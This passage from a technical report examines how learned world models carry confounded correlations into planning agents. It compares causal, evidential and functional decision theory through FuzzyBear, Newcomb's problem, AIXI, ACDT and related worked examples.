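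The network's value for the first step alone, entering the forest, is correct, which makes the search less likely to explore that branch. The search also follows a learned policy that suggests likely actions, so it tends to avoid the forest unless entering it is already the most likely action. The problem is milder when fewer than half the bears are teddies, and in this test 55% were. MuZero averages the values from all the positions in a branch, so the correct value from the first step loses its influence only after many simulations, once deeper and more biased values outnumber it. Adding explicit chance events to the tree also helped, because it made the search shallower.

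All of this makes the search rely less on the predictions that contain the correlation, but the correlation remains in the model. A larger search budget can also weaken this protection.

These results date from 2020, and the closest later work studies related questions without repeating the experiments. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on three games without chance events. The learned model was less accurate for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take. When they removed the learned policy's guidance and let the search explore freely, planning failed completely in two of the games. They conclude that the guidance also keeps the search where the model is more accurate. The agent could observe everything relevant in these games, so the errors come from a lack of experience with unusual actions, not from confounding. Rezende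 and colleagues likewise list deterministic environments as a case in which the ordinary model is correct.

*AnyGoal* (2026) points out that if a behaviour policy nearly always takes the same action in a given situation, a model can fit the data by ignoring the action and predicting what usually happens next. A planner would then get the same prediction for every candidate action, so neither CDT nor EDT would explain its choice.

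*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, a later version of MuZero that represents chance explicitly. It first predicts the situation right after the agent's move and then predicts a chance outcome. It averaged about 510,000 points in 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. In FuzzyBear, a model with this structure could represent the bear's appearance as a chance outcome between the walk and the hug. This should remove the confounding if the chance outcome records everything the behaviour policy responded to.

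### Stale and persistent correlations

The bear experiments show that a hand-written loop doesn't guarantee the causal weights P(s | h). It is tempting to conclude that the planner has become an evidential decision theorist, since the model's formula looks like EDT's. But EDT tells an agent to use the probabilities it should have if it took the action itself. The model was fitted to actions that somebody else, or an earlier version of the agent, took for other reasons. There are three sets of weights to keep apart:

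```
learned model:   P_data(s | h, a)     how s went with a in the training data
EDT:             P_now(s | h, a)      how s goes with a when this agent chooses
CDT:             P_now(s | h)         how likely s is before this agent chooses
```

Given a plan to hug, the model assigns probability 0.9 to meeting a teddy in the forest. But the planner chooses its plan at home, before there is a bear to respond to. The plan carries no information about the bear, so evidential and causal agents both assign probability 0.5 to a teddy. They value the plan at 0.25 and stay at home. The planner that leaves home is making a mistake by the standards of either theory.

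We call a correlation stale if it comes from how the behaviour policy chose and doesn't hold for the planner's choices. The hospital correlation is stale once a planner decides on discharges without knowing who has recovered. A persistent correlation holds for the planner's choices too. For example, the forecast of a predictor that has read the planner's source code will match whatever the planner does, as will the choice of an exact copy of the planner in the same situation. Only persistent correlations separate the two theories, because P_now(s | h, a) equals P_now(s | h) when the correlation is stale.

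New data from the planner's own choices can help tell causation from correlation. Suppose the planner commits to hugging before it sees the bear, and engineers keep retraining the model on a mixture of old and new forest visits. The planner hugs teddies and grizzlies alike, so hugging becomes weaker evidence of a teddy. Once about 26% of the visits in the data are the planner's own, the predicted reward drops below 0.6 and the planner stays at home. But if a predictor keeps forecasting the planner's choices correctly, those choices will only confirm the correlation.

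This test is less reliable if the agent looks at the bear and plans again before acting. In its records, hugs will then coincide with teddies, so the model will keep predicting a high reward for "visit the forest, then hug". That may be why expectimax kept failing on AvoidFuzzyBear even though the search chose the agent's real actions. EDT still doesn't recommend the forest, because at home the agent is choosing only whether to go, and the expected reward given that it goes is at most 0.5. The mistake comes from treating the later hug as something the agent can decide now, and it depends on whether the planner evaluates fixed sequences of actions or rules for responding to what it sees.

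Stale correlations can also distort what an agent infers from its past actions. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) studies agents that act by predicting what an expert would do next. If the expert knew something that the agent doesn't, the agent can mistake its own action for evidence about the task. An agent that imitates the old forest policy but can't see the bear might hug it and then conclude that it must be a teddy. *Shaking the foundations* calls such errors delusions and says that an agent must treat the actions it has generated as interventions. It adds that the effect is negligible when the agent's observations reveal enough of what the expert knew. Both decision theories allow past actions to count as evidence, but only about things that influenced how the agent actually chose.

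FuzzyBear therefore supports only part of the counterargument. It shows that a learned model can carry correlations from the data into the planner and change its choice, even though the search loop is hand-written. It doesn't show an agent choosing as EDT recommends, because an EDT agent would ignore every correlation in these experiments. Rezende and colleagues present the result as a planning error and discuss neither EDT nor Newcomb's problem.

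### Learning from other people's Newcomb choices

To see evidential behaviour return, we need training data from a problem with a persistent correlation. Suppose that 10,000 people have faced Newcomb's problem, that half of them took one box, and that the predictor was right about 90% of each group. An engineer records each person's choice and payoff:

| | Number of people | Found the opaque box full | Average payoff |
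|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 5,000 | 4,500 | $900,000 |
| Took both boxes | 5,000 | 500 | $101,000 |

The engineer trains a model on these records and connects it to the loop from the start of this report, leaving the loop's code unchanged. When the loop inserts "one box", the model returns an expected payoff of $900,000. When it inserts "both boxes", the model returns $101,000, so the loop chooses one box.

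The planner with an explicit belief state needed an extra `update` line to reach this result. Here the training data make that line unnecessary, so the loop is the original one. The model only has to learn two averages, and it needn't represent the predictor, the opaque box or anyone's predisposition.

Whether this makes the planner's choice evidential depends on how somebody filled the box that the planner now faces. If the same predictor has forecast the planner's choice with 90% accuracy, the correlation persists, and EDT also recommends one box. But suppose the predictor can forecast only people, and it tossed a coin to decide whether to put the million in the planner's box. The records are then stale. If the agent knows about the coin, both theories tell it to take both boxes, while a model trained only on the human records still leads it to take one:

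| How the planner's opaque box was filled | Learned model | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| By an accurate forecast of the planner | One box ($900,000 against $101,000) | One box ($900,000 against $101,000) | Both boxes ($501,000 against $500,000) |
| By a coin toss | One box ($900,000 against $101,000) | Both boxes ($501,000 against $500,000) | Both boxes ($501,000 against $500,000) |

A copy of the agent can produce the same pattern. Suppose that two copies of a planner play a game in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the copies' choices matched in every recorded game, and the records include both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the model predicts 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the loop cooperates. A causal agent defects, because defecting is worth 1 more whatever the copy does. If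 an unrelated program that always defects replaces the copy, and the model receives no sign of the change, the loop keeps cooperating and gets 0.

An evidential agent in these situations would need to know whether the correlation in the records extends to its own choices. It can't learn that from records of other people's choices alone, however many there are. It needs information about how the predictor works, or results from cases where the predictor forecast the agent's own choices.

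## What would make a learned model's predictions interventional?

An ordinary learned model departs from CDT's weights because of a single factor, the behaviour policy's probability π(a | s, h). If that probability is the same in every hidden state, it cancels:

```
P(s | h, a)  =  P(s | h) · π(a | h)  /  Σ_s' P(s' | h) · π(a | h)  =  P(s | h)
```

A network trained on such data learns the causal weights, even though the training method hasn't changed. So one approach is to arrange the data so that the factor cancels. Another is to record enough about the behaviour policy to correct for it afterwards.

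### Random actions and complete observations

The factor cancels if a random number generator chooses the actions, as in a randomised experiment. Rezende and colleagues agree that this works but say it scales badly, because a policy whose actions don't depend on its surroundings needs an enormous amount of data to explore the interesting situations. A compromise is to follow a competent policy most of the time, occasionally replace its action with a random one, and record each replacement. For a single decision, a model trained only on the cases with random actions makes interventional predictions, although this leaves most of the data unused.

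The random numbers must also be unrelated to the hidden state, which some predictors make impossible. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a predictor that knows the agent's policy, perhaps from its source code, and so knows the probability of each action but not which one the random numbers will produce. They contrast this with the more usual setup, in which the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Suppose people toss coins to choose their boxes, and a predictor of actions foresees the results 90% of the time. Those who take one box still find it full 90% of the time, so a model trained on everyone's results predicts $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. A causal theorist would say that this experiment was not properly randomised, because the coin tosses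 were correlated with the contents of the box.

The factor also cancels if the model receives everything the behaviour policy used. The policy's choice then depends only on h, so the action carries no further information about s. The tickle defence describes this situation, with the model in place of the agent that knows its own motives.

For plans of several steps, the model must also take in whatever the policy would have observed along the way. Rezende and colleagues prove that a model makes interventional predictions if it generates each observation in turn and feeds it back into the next prediction. For two actions, with y₁ and y₂ for the observations that follow them, the proof comes down to

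```
P(y₁, y₂ | h, do(a₀), do(a₁))  =  P(y₁ | h, a₀) · P(y₂ | h, a₀, y₁, a₁)
```

Both factors on the right are ordinary conditional probabilities, which a network can learn from records. The second is safe to use because the policy chose a₁ based only on h, a₀ and y₁, which the model also has. Engineers can train such a model once and use it to evaluate any policy. But irrelevant background detail makes the simulations noisier, and a tree search would have to branch on every image that might appear.

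### Adjusting for the intended action

Researchers who work with other people's data often don't know which variables confounded it. Rezende and colleagues point out that confounders are easier to identify in reinforcement learning, because engineers build the agent that produces the data and can record any step of its computation between its internal state and its action.

A step z in the agent's choice of action is a backdoor variable if the agent's internal state influences the action only through z. One example is the intended action, which the policy selects before any random exploration. Once we know the intended action, the action carried out gives no further information about the hidden state, because the two can differ only through random exploration.

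Backdoor adjustment changes one set of weights:

```
ordinary:   P(y | h, a)      =  Σ_z  P(z | h, a)  ·  P(y | h, z, a)

adjusted:   P(y | h, do(a))  =  Σ_z  P(z | h)     ·  P(y | h, z, a)
```

The ordinary prediction weights each intention by how common it is among records with the candidate action. The adjusted prediction weights it by how common it is among all records with history h, so the weights are the same for every candidate. In FuzzyBear, the adjustment lowers the predicted reward for hugging to the correct 0.25.

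The formula needs examples of every action following every intention, because otherwise the model cannot learn P(y | h, z, a) for the missing combinations. Exploration supplies these examples slowly. Rezende and colleagues explored with probability 0.01 in their tree-search experiments, so with two actions to choose from, the action carried out would differ from the intended one only about once in 200 decisions.

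Their causal partial model applies the adjustment at every step of a simulated plan. The network has an internal state m, which starts out as a summary of the history and the first action. At each later step it predicts z before it receives the candidate action:

```
z = sample(P(z | m))            # what the old policy would have intended here
a = planner's next action       # may depend on z
m = update(m, z, a)
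y = sample(P(y | m))            # for example, the reward
```

In a tree search, z becomes a chance event, like the roll of a die between two moves. The model never has to generate an image. In the forest example, it predicts whether the old policy would have intended to hug, which is a proxy for the kind of bear.

Engineers can choose which step to record. The agent's whole internal state contains the most information about the situation, but it is hard to predict and full of irrelevant detail. The probabilities that the policy gave to each action are more compact. The intended action requires the least computation, because the number of branches it adds to the search depends only on how many actions there are, however complex the images are. Rezende and colleagues could reuse MuZero's policy network to predict it, since that network already learns which actions the agent intends.

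The correction protects only against changes of policy, and Rezende and colleagues leave other changes in the environment to future work. Their model can simulate only policies that depend on the starting point, earlier actions and the recorded values of z. To evaluate a policy that responds to anything else, engineers have to collect data with that policy and retrain the model. The method also needs a record of z. The 10,000 people in the earlier Newcomb example left records of their choices and payoffs but not of their intentions, so nobody could adjust the model trained on those records.

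### Scenarios that do not depend on the action

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, separate the action from everything else in the structure of the model. They write each outcome as a fixed function of the action and a scenario, a random variable that covers whatever the agent cannot influence. A planner could use such a model like this:

```
scenarios = [sample(P(u | h)) for i in range(1000)]      # drawn before the loop

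for a in candidate_actions:
    value[a] = average of U(f(h, a, u)) over u in scenarios
```

Buesing and colleagues illustrate the idea with Alice, who had two job offers and took one. The scenario includes the working conditions at both companies. Given a scenario, the function f returns the result of taking either job, so Alice can compare them in the same scenario. She couldn't do that with a model that only gave the probability of each result for each job.

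After a month at work, Alice can infer which scenarios are likely and ask how the other job would have gone in them. Buesing and colleagues' algorithm does the same with recorded episodes. It infers the scenario behind an episode, replaces the old policy with a new one, and runs the functions again. They prove that the average result is unbiased if the model matches the environment. They tested the algorithm on a partly hidden version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where the scenario is the level's initial layout, and report that it worked better than evaluating policies on levels sampled from the model.

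Drawing scenarios independently of the action doesn't by itself make a learned model interventional. For example, a network could fit the records of the behaviour policy that hugs 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1. It would return a reward of 1 for hugging when u is below 0.9, and −0.5 otherwise. The scenario is independent of the action, but the predicted reward is still 0.85 because f incorporates the old policy's choices. Buesing and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only behaviour policies that respond to the recorded history, so they also rely on complete observation.

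*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) applies causal models to planning when the environment may have changed. POMDPs are decision problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. The planner represents a change as an intervention on the causal model and keeps a joint belief about the hidden state and which change has occurred. Over a finite number of steps, the value of the best plan is still a piecewise linear and convex function of this belief, as in an ordinary POMDP, so a standard family of planning methods still applies. This planner has the explicit belief state that the by-construction argument depends on, and its belief also covers uncertainty about how the environment works.

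### Do capable agents learn causal models anyway?

Engineers might not need any of these methods if capable agents acquired causal models on their own. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

Richens and Everitt study a causal graph with one decision and one utility. A change, or distribution shift, is an intervention on the environment's variables, such as fixing one of them or adding noise to it. The agent learns which shift has occurred and responds with a policy. If its policies are optimal for every shift in the set, we can use them to reconstruct the graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If each policy falls short of the optimum by at most δ, we can reconstruct an approximate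 model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that we can use a good enough causal model to find good policies under these shifts.

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a small example of how an agent's choices can reveal causal probabilities. The agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a variable A is 0 or 1. An intervention sets another variable, B, to 0 with probability q, and otherwise sets A to 1. Guessing 0 is the better choice when q · P(A = 0 | do(B = 0)) is more than one half. So if an optimal agent switches its guess at q = 5/7, P(A = 0 | do(B = 0)) must be 0.7. We can work out the rest of the model by observing where the agent switches its choice under many such mixtures.

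The theorem assumes that the variables include all common causes. It also assumes that the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well without knowing them. A few finely tuned environments are exceptions. For planners, the most restrictive assumption is that the decision does not affect anything in the environment that matters for the utility. This is true of a system that labels images, but a planner usually acts to change something.

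Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and Ceriscioli and Mohan extend it. However, their 2025 workshop version takes as given how the decision changes the variables it directly affects, which is what a planner's model has to get right. Their later paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), also proves the result for agents that affect their environment, and applies it to sequential decisions with a partly hidden state.

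Even a complete causal model would not determine the agent's decision theory. An agent could compute both P(y | h, a) and P(y | h, do(a)) from such a model, and an evidential agent would use the first. Richens and Everitt define a policy's expected utility with the do-operator, so their standard of good performance is causal by definition. They also exclude shifts that change the agent's decision. Their theorem is therefore a reason to expect robust agents to have causal knowledge, but it doesn't show whether an agent treats its own choice as evidence.

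### Newcomb's problem with recorded intentions

In the bear experiments, the correlation was out of date, so removing it improved the planner by the standards of both theories. The next, illustrative example applies the same correction to a correlation that persists.

An agent faces Newcomb's problem 10,000 times. The predictor reads the agent's intended choice perfectly and fills the opaque box if the agent intends to take only that box. The agent intends each choice half the time. After the predictor has acted, a random number generator replaces 20% of the choices with a uniformly random one. Half of these replacements match the agent's intention, so the agent carries out its intended choice 90% of the time.

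| Intended | Carried out | Number of records | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 4,500 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | 500 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | 500 | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 4,500 | $1,000 |

An ordinary model sees only the action and the payoff. Of the 5,000 records in which the agent took one box, 90% have a full box, against 10% of those in which it took both. The adjusted model also sees the intention, and gives each intention a weight of 0.5 whichever action the planner inserts:

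```
                 ordinary model                       adjusted model

one box:     0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0            0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0
             = 900,000                            = 500,000

both boxes:  0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000        0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000
             = 101,000                            = 501,000
```

The planner takes one box with the ordinary model and both boxes with the adjusted model, using the same loop and records. The adjusted values match those of the planner with an explicit belief state, although nobody gave this model the information that the contents of the box are fixed before the choice.

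### What happens when the planner is deployed

The planner now faces the same predictor with exploration switched off, and the predictor reads the output of the planner's search. With the adjusted model, the search selects both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the planner receives $1,000 instead of the $501,000 its model predicted. A planner with the ordinary model receives $1,000,000.

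A causal decision theorist accepts this result. By the time the planner acts, the box is empty, and taking it alone would have paid nothing. The prediction of $501,000 was far too high because the old agent intended to take one box half the time and the new planner never does. But correcting this would lower both values by the same amount, to $0 for one box and $1,000 for both, and the planner would still take both. A causal theorist wants the model to predict the difference in value between the two actions correctly, and the adjusted model does.

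To an evidential decision theorist, the adjustment is a mistake because it treats the intention as a background fact that has even odds whatever the planner does. The predictor now reads the planner's own intention, which is the result of the search. If the search selects one box, the intention is to take one box and the box is full. The adjusted value for one box gives half its weight to the case in which the agent intended to take both boxes but took one. That case occurred in the records only because some actions were randomly replaced, and it can't occur with exploration switched off. The evidential values are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both.

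Both theorists accept every number in the table of records. They disagree about whether the planner should hold its own intention fixed while it compares actions. If the predictor had instead read the old agent's intention, before the planner took over, the correlation would no longer hold, and both theorists would recommend taking both boxes.

They would also agree about an earlier decision. Suppose an engineer has to choose a model for the planner before the predictor examines it. Installing the ordinary model causes the predictor to fill the box, so even a causal decision theorist would install that model.

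Bell and colleagues give a more everyday example of this gap between a sound experiment's results and what happens after deployment. A self-driving car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which. The experiment may show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the slower journeys. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they drive carefully, drivers may cut in front of them more often. Journeys then take longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The results differ because the experiment measured the effect of careful driving on one day, while other drivers' expectations stayed the same.

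### Retraining on the planner's own choices

After deployment, engineers can retrain a planner's model on the planner's own choices, and this may change which action looks best.

Bell and colleagues study this kind of feedback for value-based learners, which have no model of the world. Such a learner estimates the value of each action, updates its estimates from experience, and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 if the box is full and 0 otherwise, and taking both always pays 5 more. The box is full with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent's policy takes one box. An agent earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is to always take one box, even though taking both boxes pays more under any fixed policy.

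The paper's main theorem is that if a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the final policy must be strongly ratifiable. A policy is strongly ratifiable, a term from philosophical decision theory, if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes qualifies, because an agent that settled on one box would discover through exploration that taking both pays more.

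The result depends on continued exploration. Without it, the final policy only has to be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes have equal value. Always taking one box meets this condition because the agent no longer tries the alternative.

The theorem concerns value-based learners, not planners, and Bell and colleagues leave agents with a model to future work. In the illustrative example, however, the ordinary model only has to learn the average payoff of two actions, which makes it equivalent to a value-based learner's table. Suppose that engineers turn the 20% exploration back on and retrain the ordinary model after each large batch of choices, using only the latest batch:

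| Intention during the batch | Predicted for one box | Predicted for both boxes | Planner's next intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (the original records) | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes |
| Always both boxes | $0 | $1,000 | Both boxes |

In the second batch, the box is always full, so the planner's random deviations earn an extra $1,000. The intention no longer varies, so it can't act as a confounder. With the retrained model, the planner takes both boxes. The next batch's data still favor that choice, but the payoff is much lower. The planner ends up making the causal choice although nobody adjusted its model.

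This changes if the engineers keep the original 10,000 records and add every new choice to them. Taking both boxes then looks better only after about 44 million choices. Once the planner switches, the box is empty and taking both nearly always pays only $1,000. The average for taking both boxes soon falls again, and the planner returns to one box. It keeps switching, but spends almost all its time intending to take one box. This is compatible with the theorem, which applies only if the policy settles.

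In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to pick each city with probability one half. Bell and colleagues show that a learner never converges to any policy in this problem if it nearly always takes its highest-valued action and never stops exploring. A planner that always takes the best predicted action cannot adopt the half-and-half policy either.

Retraining has a different effect if the predictor forecasts the action itself, including the random replacements. The opaque box is then full in 90% of the cases in which the agent takes one box, whatever it intended. Every new batch supports the same predictions, $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so the planner keeps taking one box. Adjusting for the intended choice doesn't change these predictions, because the random numbers are now correlated with the predictor's forecast too, and the recorded intention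 contains no information about them.

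## If the model learns that choices and predictions move together, is the planner still causal?

When a predictor keeps forecasting a planner's actions correctly, taking one box goes with a full box in the data each time the planner's model is retrained. The model can then represent the action as causing the box to be full. A planner using this model varies only the action and follows its modeled effects, in line with CDT, and still takes one box.

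AIXI, an idealised learning agent, shows how this can happen. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, defined it by a formula that no computer can evaluate but that leaves nothing vague. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations. Each program reads AIXI's actions from an input tape and prints what AIXI observes, including its rewards. AIXI drops the programs that fail to reproduce its history and weights the rest by length, so that each extra bit halves a program's weight. For a single remaining decision, the search comes down to

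```
value(a)  =  Σ_q  w(q | h)  ·  (reward that program q prints after reading a)
```

This is CDT's sum, with the program q in the place of the hidden state. The weights are the same for every candidate action.

Now put AIXI in a repeated Newcomb's problem with a predictor that never errs. Three short programs matter at the start:

| Program | Prints after "one box" | Prints after "both boxes" |
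|---|---|---|
| The box is always full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The box is always empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| The box is full if the tape reads "one box" | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Once AIXI has tried both actions, only the program that reads the tape survives. A rival program could store a list of every box's contents, regardless of the actions, but that list grows by one bit each round. If the tape-reading program is 10 bits longer than the rival without its list, the two have equal weight after 10 rounds. After 20 rounds, the tape-reading program has about 1,000 times as much weight. AIXI then expects $1,000,000 from one box and $1,000 from both, so it takes one box.

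The predictor fills the box before AIXI chooses, but a program that models the problem can set the contents afterwards. Hutter's definition constrains only the order in which a program reads actions and prints observations. AIXI sees what was in the opaque box after choosing, so the program can read the action first and copy that one bit to set the contents. It doesn't need to simulate the predictor, which would be impossible because no program can compute AIXI's choices. Copying the action doesn't work with transparent boxes, because the program must print the contents before it reads the choice.

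AIXI still has to come across evidence that choices and predictions move together. If it has only ever taken both boxes, the program with an always-empty box fits its history and is shorter than the tape-reading programs. Hutter proves that AIXI's predictions converge for the actions it takes, but not for the alternatives. In a single round, AIXI takes one box only if tape-reading programs hold more than 0.1% of the weight. If they hold slightly less, 1 part in 1,025, AIXI takes both boxes when one round remains, but tries one box when two remain, because if the box is full it can take it again in the last round.

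### Two routes to the same choice

AIXI's correlation sits inside a hypothesis about what actions do. A correlation can also enter through the weights on the hypotheses, as it does in EDT. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI, whose programs generate the agent's actions along with its observations:

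```
AIXI:         Σ_q  w(q | h)     ·  (what q predicts, given h and a)

joint AIXI:   Σ_q  w(q | h, a)  ·  (what q predicts, given h and a)
```

In joint AIXI, a candidate action raises the weight of every program likely to produce it. Wyeth and Hutter call the original mixture "explicitly causal" and say the joint version encodes a kind of evidential decision theory.

Wyeth and Hutter show that the evidential version, joint AIXI, can be worse than AIXI at noticing a predictor. They consider an environment where the agent's reward, 1 or 0, copies its last action. This is close to a perfect Newcomb predictor without the extra $1,000. For some sequences of actions, AIXI learns the pattern but joint AIXI never learns to predict it reliably. These sequences are adversarial, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce one. They also show that rescaling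 joint AIXI's predictions to sum to one removes the failure in deterministic environments.

### Letting experience draw the arrows

AIXI has no causal graph, only programs. A proposal called ACDT, short for "(a)causal decision theory", gives an agent with an explicit graph the same freedom:

1. Cut the arrows that point into the decision, as CDT does.
2. Add possible arrows from the decision to every other variable.
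3. Use experience to find the graph that predicts best.
4. Choose as CDT recommends in that graph.

In Newcomb's problem, an ACDT agent that has tried both options a few times finds that adding an arrow from its choice to the prediction in its causal graph improves its forecasts, so it takes one box. The proposal doesn't specify what such an arrow represents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent can't represent that the two players are identical, but it can learn that the other player always makes the same choice it does, and then it cooperates.

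XOR blackmail is harder. A house may have termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether it does and also foresees how the owner would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay. Suppose that 10% of houses have termites:

| Owner's habit | Letters received | Houses with termites, among those with letters | Average loss per house |
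|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 90% of houses | None | $100,900 |
| Always refuses | 10% of houses | All | $100,000 |

For someone who has received the letter, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, so an evidential agent pays. A causal agent refuses, because paying doesn't remove termites. Owners who pay lose $900 more on average than owners who refuse.

An ACDT agent has to consider arrows from its decision to both the termites and the letter. According to the proposal, enough experience will favour the arrow to the letter, and the agent will then refuse to pay. The data support this if they cover every house, because the share with termites is 10% whether the agent habitually pays or refuses, while the share with letters changes. Data from only houses that received letters would wrongly support the arrow to the termites.

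Even with the right arrow in the causal graph, the agent's choice depends on the order of the calculation. If the agent conditions on the letter and then sets its decision, the probability of termites stays fixed and it refuses to pay. If it sets its decision and then conditions on the letter, paying again implies that the house has no termites, so it pays.

ACDT in its basic form fails at counterfactual mugging. In this problem, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that pays gains $4,950 per toss on average. But on tails the coin has already landed, and on heads the agent makes no decision from which an arrow could start. So ACDT refuses to pay unless it sees the game often enough to learn a link between paying on tails and receiving money on heads, or the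 graph represents its whole policy instead of one decision.

All these verdicts depend on feedback. An ACDT agent that has only watched other people play Newcomb's problem must first learn that their results are relevant to its own case. A programmer can speed this up by giving the agent prior beliefs about which causal graphs are likely. If the agent never gets feedback, as in a proposed bargain with agents it can never observe, it may never add the arrow to its graph.

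### Setting the act or setting the procedure

ACDT gets one-boxing by adding an arrow to the act. Functional decision theory gets it by setting a different variable:

```
CDT:   E[U | h, do(my act = a)]

FDT:   E[U | do(output of my decision procedure, given h, = a)]
```

*Functional Decision Theory* explains the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both add 6,288 and 1,048 and one shows 7,336, the other will too, although no signal passes between them. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the other calculator. So when an FDT agent considers taking one box, it imagines the prediction changing along with the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000.

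FDT ignores some correlations between choices and outcomes. In the smoking story, the gene doesn't compute the agent's decision procedure, so the agent treats the chance of cancer as fixed when comparing its options, and smokes. Applying FDT therefore requires knowing which correlations come from a shared computation. *Functional Decision Theory* takes a graph of these dependencies as given, and says that learning one from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. MacDermott and colleagues raise the same problem. Records of similar agents' choices can supply the information EDT needs, and a properly randomised experiment can supply what CDT needs, but nobody has described a procedure that would do this for FDT, even in principle.

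A learned model leaves it unclear which variable the planner sets. The training records have one column for the action. If a copy of the planner always took the same action, changing the entry in that column changes the prediction for both players, as if the planner had set the output of their shared procedure. The same records would fit a model in which one player's action caused the other's. Only cases in which the action differs from the procedure's output can distinguish these explanations, such as when a hardware fault changes one robot's movement after the search has finished.

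### When the model contains the planner's own code

To set the output of a decision procedure wherever it runs, a model must represent that procedure. This creates a difficulty even in a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, writing for MIRI, a research institute that works on the theory of AI, describe an agent that knows its own source code and reasons by proof:

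```
def A():
    search for a proof of a statement of the form
        "if A() = 5 then I get x, and if A() = 10 then I get y",  with x > y
    if the search finds one:  return 5
    otherwise:                return 10
```

The agent receives whichever amount it picks, so there should be no proof that favors taking $5, and it should take $10. But if it searches for proofs long enough, it takes $5.

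Let S be the statement "if A() = 5 then I get 5, and if A() = 10 then I get 0". If S has a proof, the agent finds it and takes $5, which makes the part about $5 true. The part about $10 is also true, because the agent doesn't take $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's proof system can verify this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and the agent finds it.

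The statement that condemns the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take it, so further thought won't expose an error.

Demski and Garrabrant consider forcing the agent to try every action occasionally, at moments it can't foresee. This usually gives the agent realistic expectations, but not when others respond to its reliable behaviour, as other drivers do with the self-driving cars. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The agent might get away with a rare, random theft, but it wouldn't get the job if it stole reliably.

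The five-and-ten problem does not arise for an ordinary planner, because `model(h, a)` accepts any action as input and contains no copy of `choose`. AIXI avoids it in the same way. The problem arises when engineers give the model the planner's code so that it can predict what copies and predictors will do. FDT requires this kind of knowledge, as well as a way to suppose that a fixed function returns an output it does not return. *Functional Decision Theory* describes the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions as the theory's main drawback compared with CDT.

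### An infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem

One can avoid dealing with the agent's code by writing into the model how the predictor responds to the agent. The workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) does this. For questions it can't put probabilities on, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of hypotheses and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across that set.

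Their Newcomb's problem puts $1 in the clear box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent picks a probability p of taking one box. A predictor of accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads p and makes its forecast:

```
P(forecast is one box)  =  p · (2α − 1)  +  (1 − α)

expected reward         =  (11 − 10α)  +  p · (20α − 11)
```

The second line follows from the first and the payoffs. The reward rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below it. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, which earned it the best available reward.

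Because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, it had nothing to learn. It also had no rival hypotheses to guard against, so its choice came from the formula and not from worst-case reasoning. They didn't run causal or evidential agents on this problem, but argued that a causal agent would take both boxes and that an evidential one would take one box for the wrong reason. The test can't support the point about reasons, because with these payoffs an evidential agent also switches at an accuracy of 0.55 and would make the same choices.

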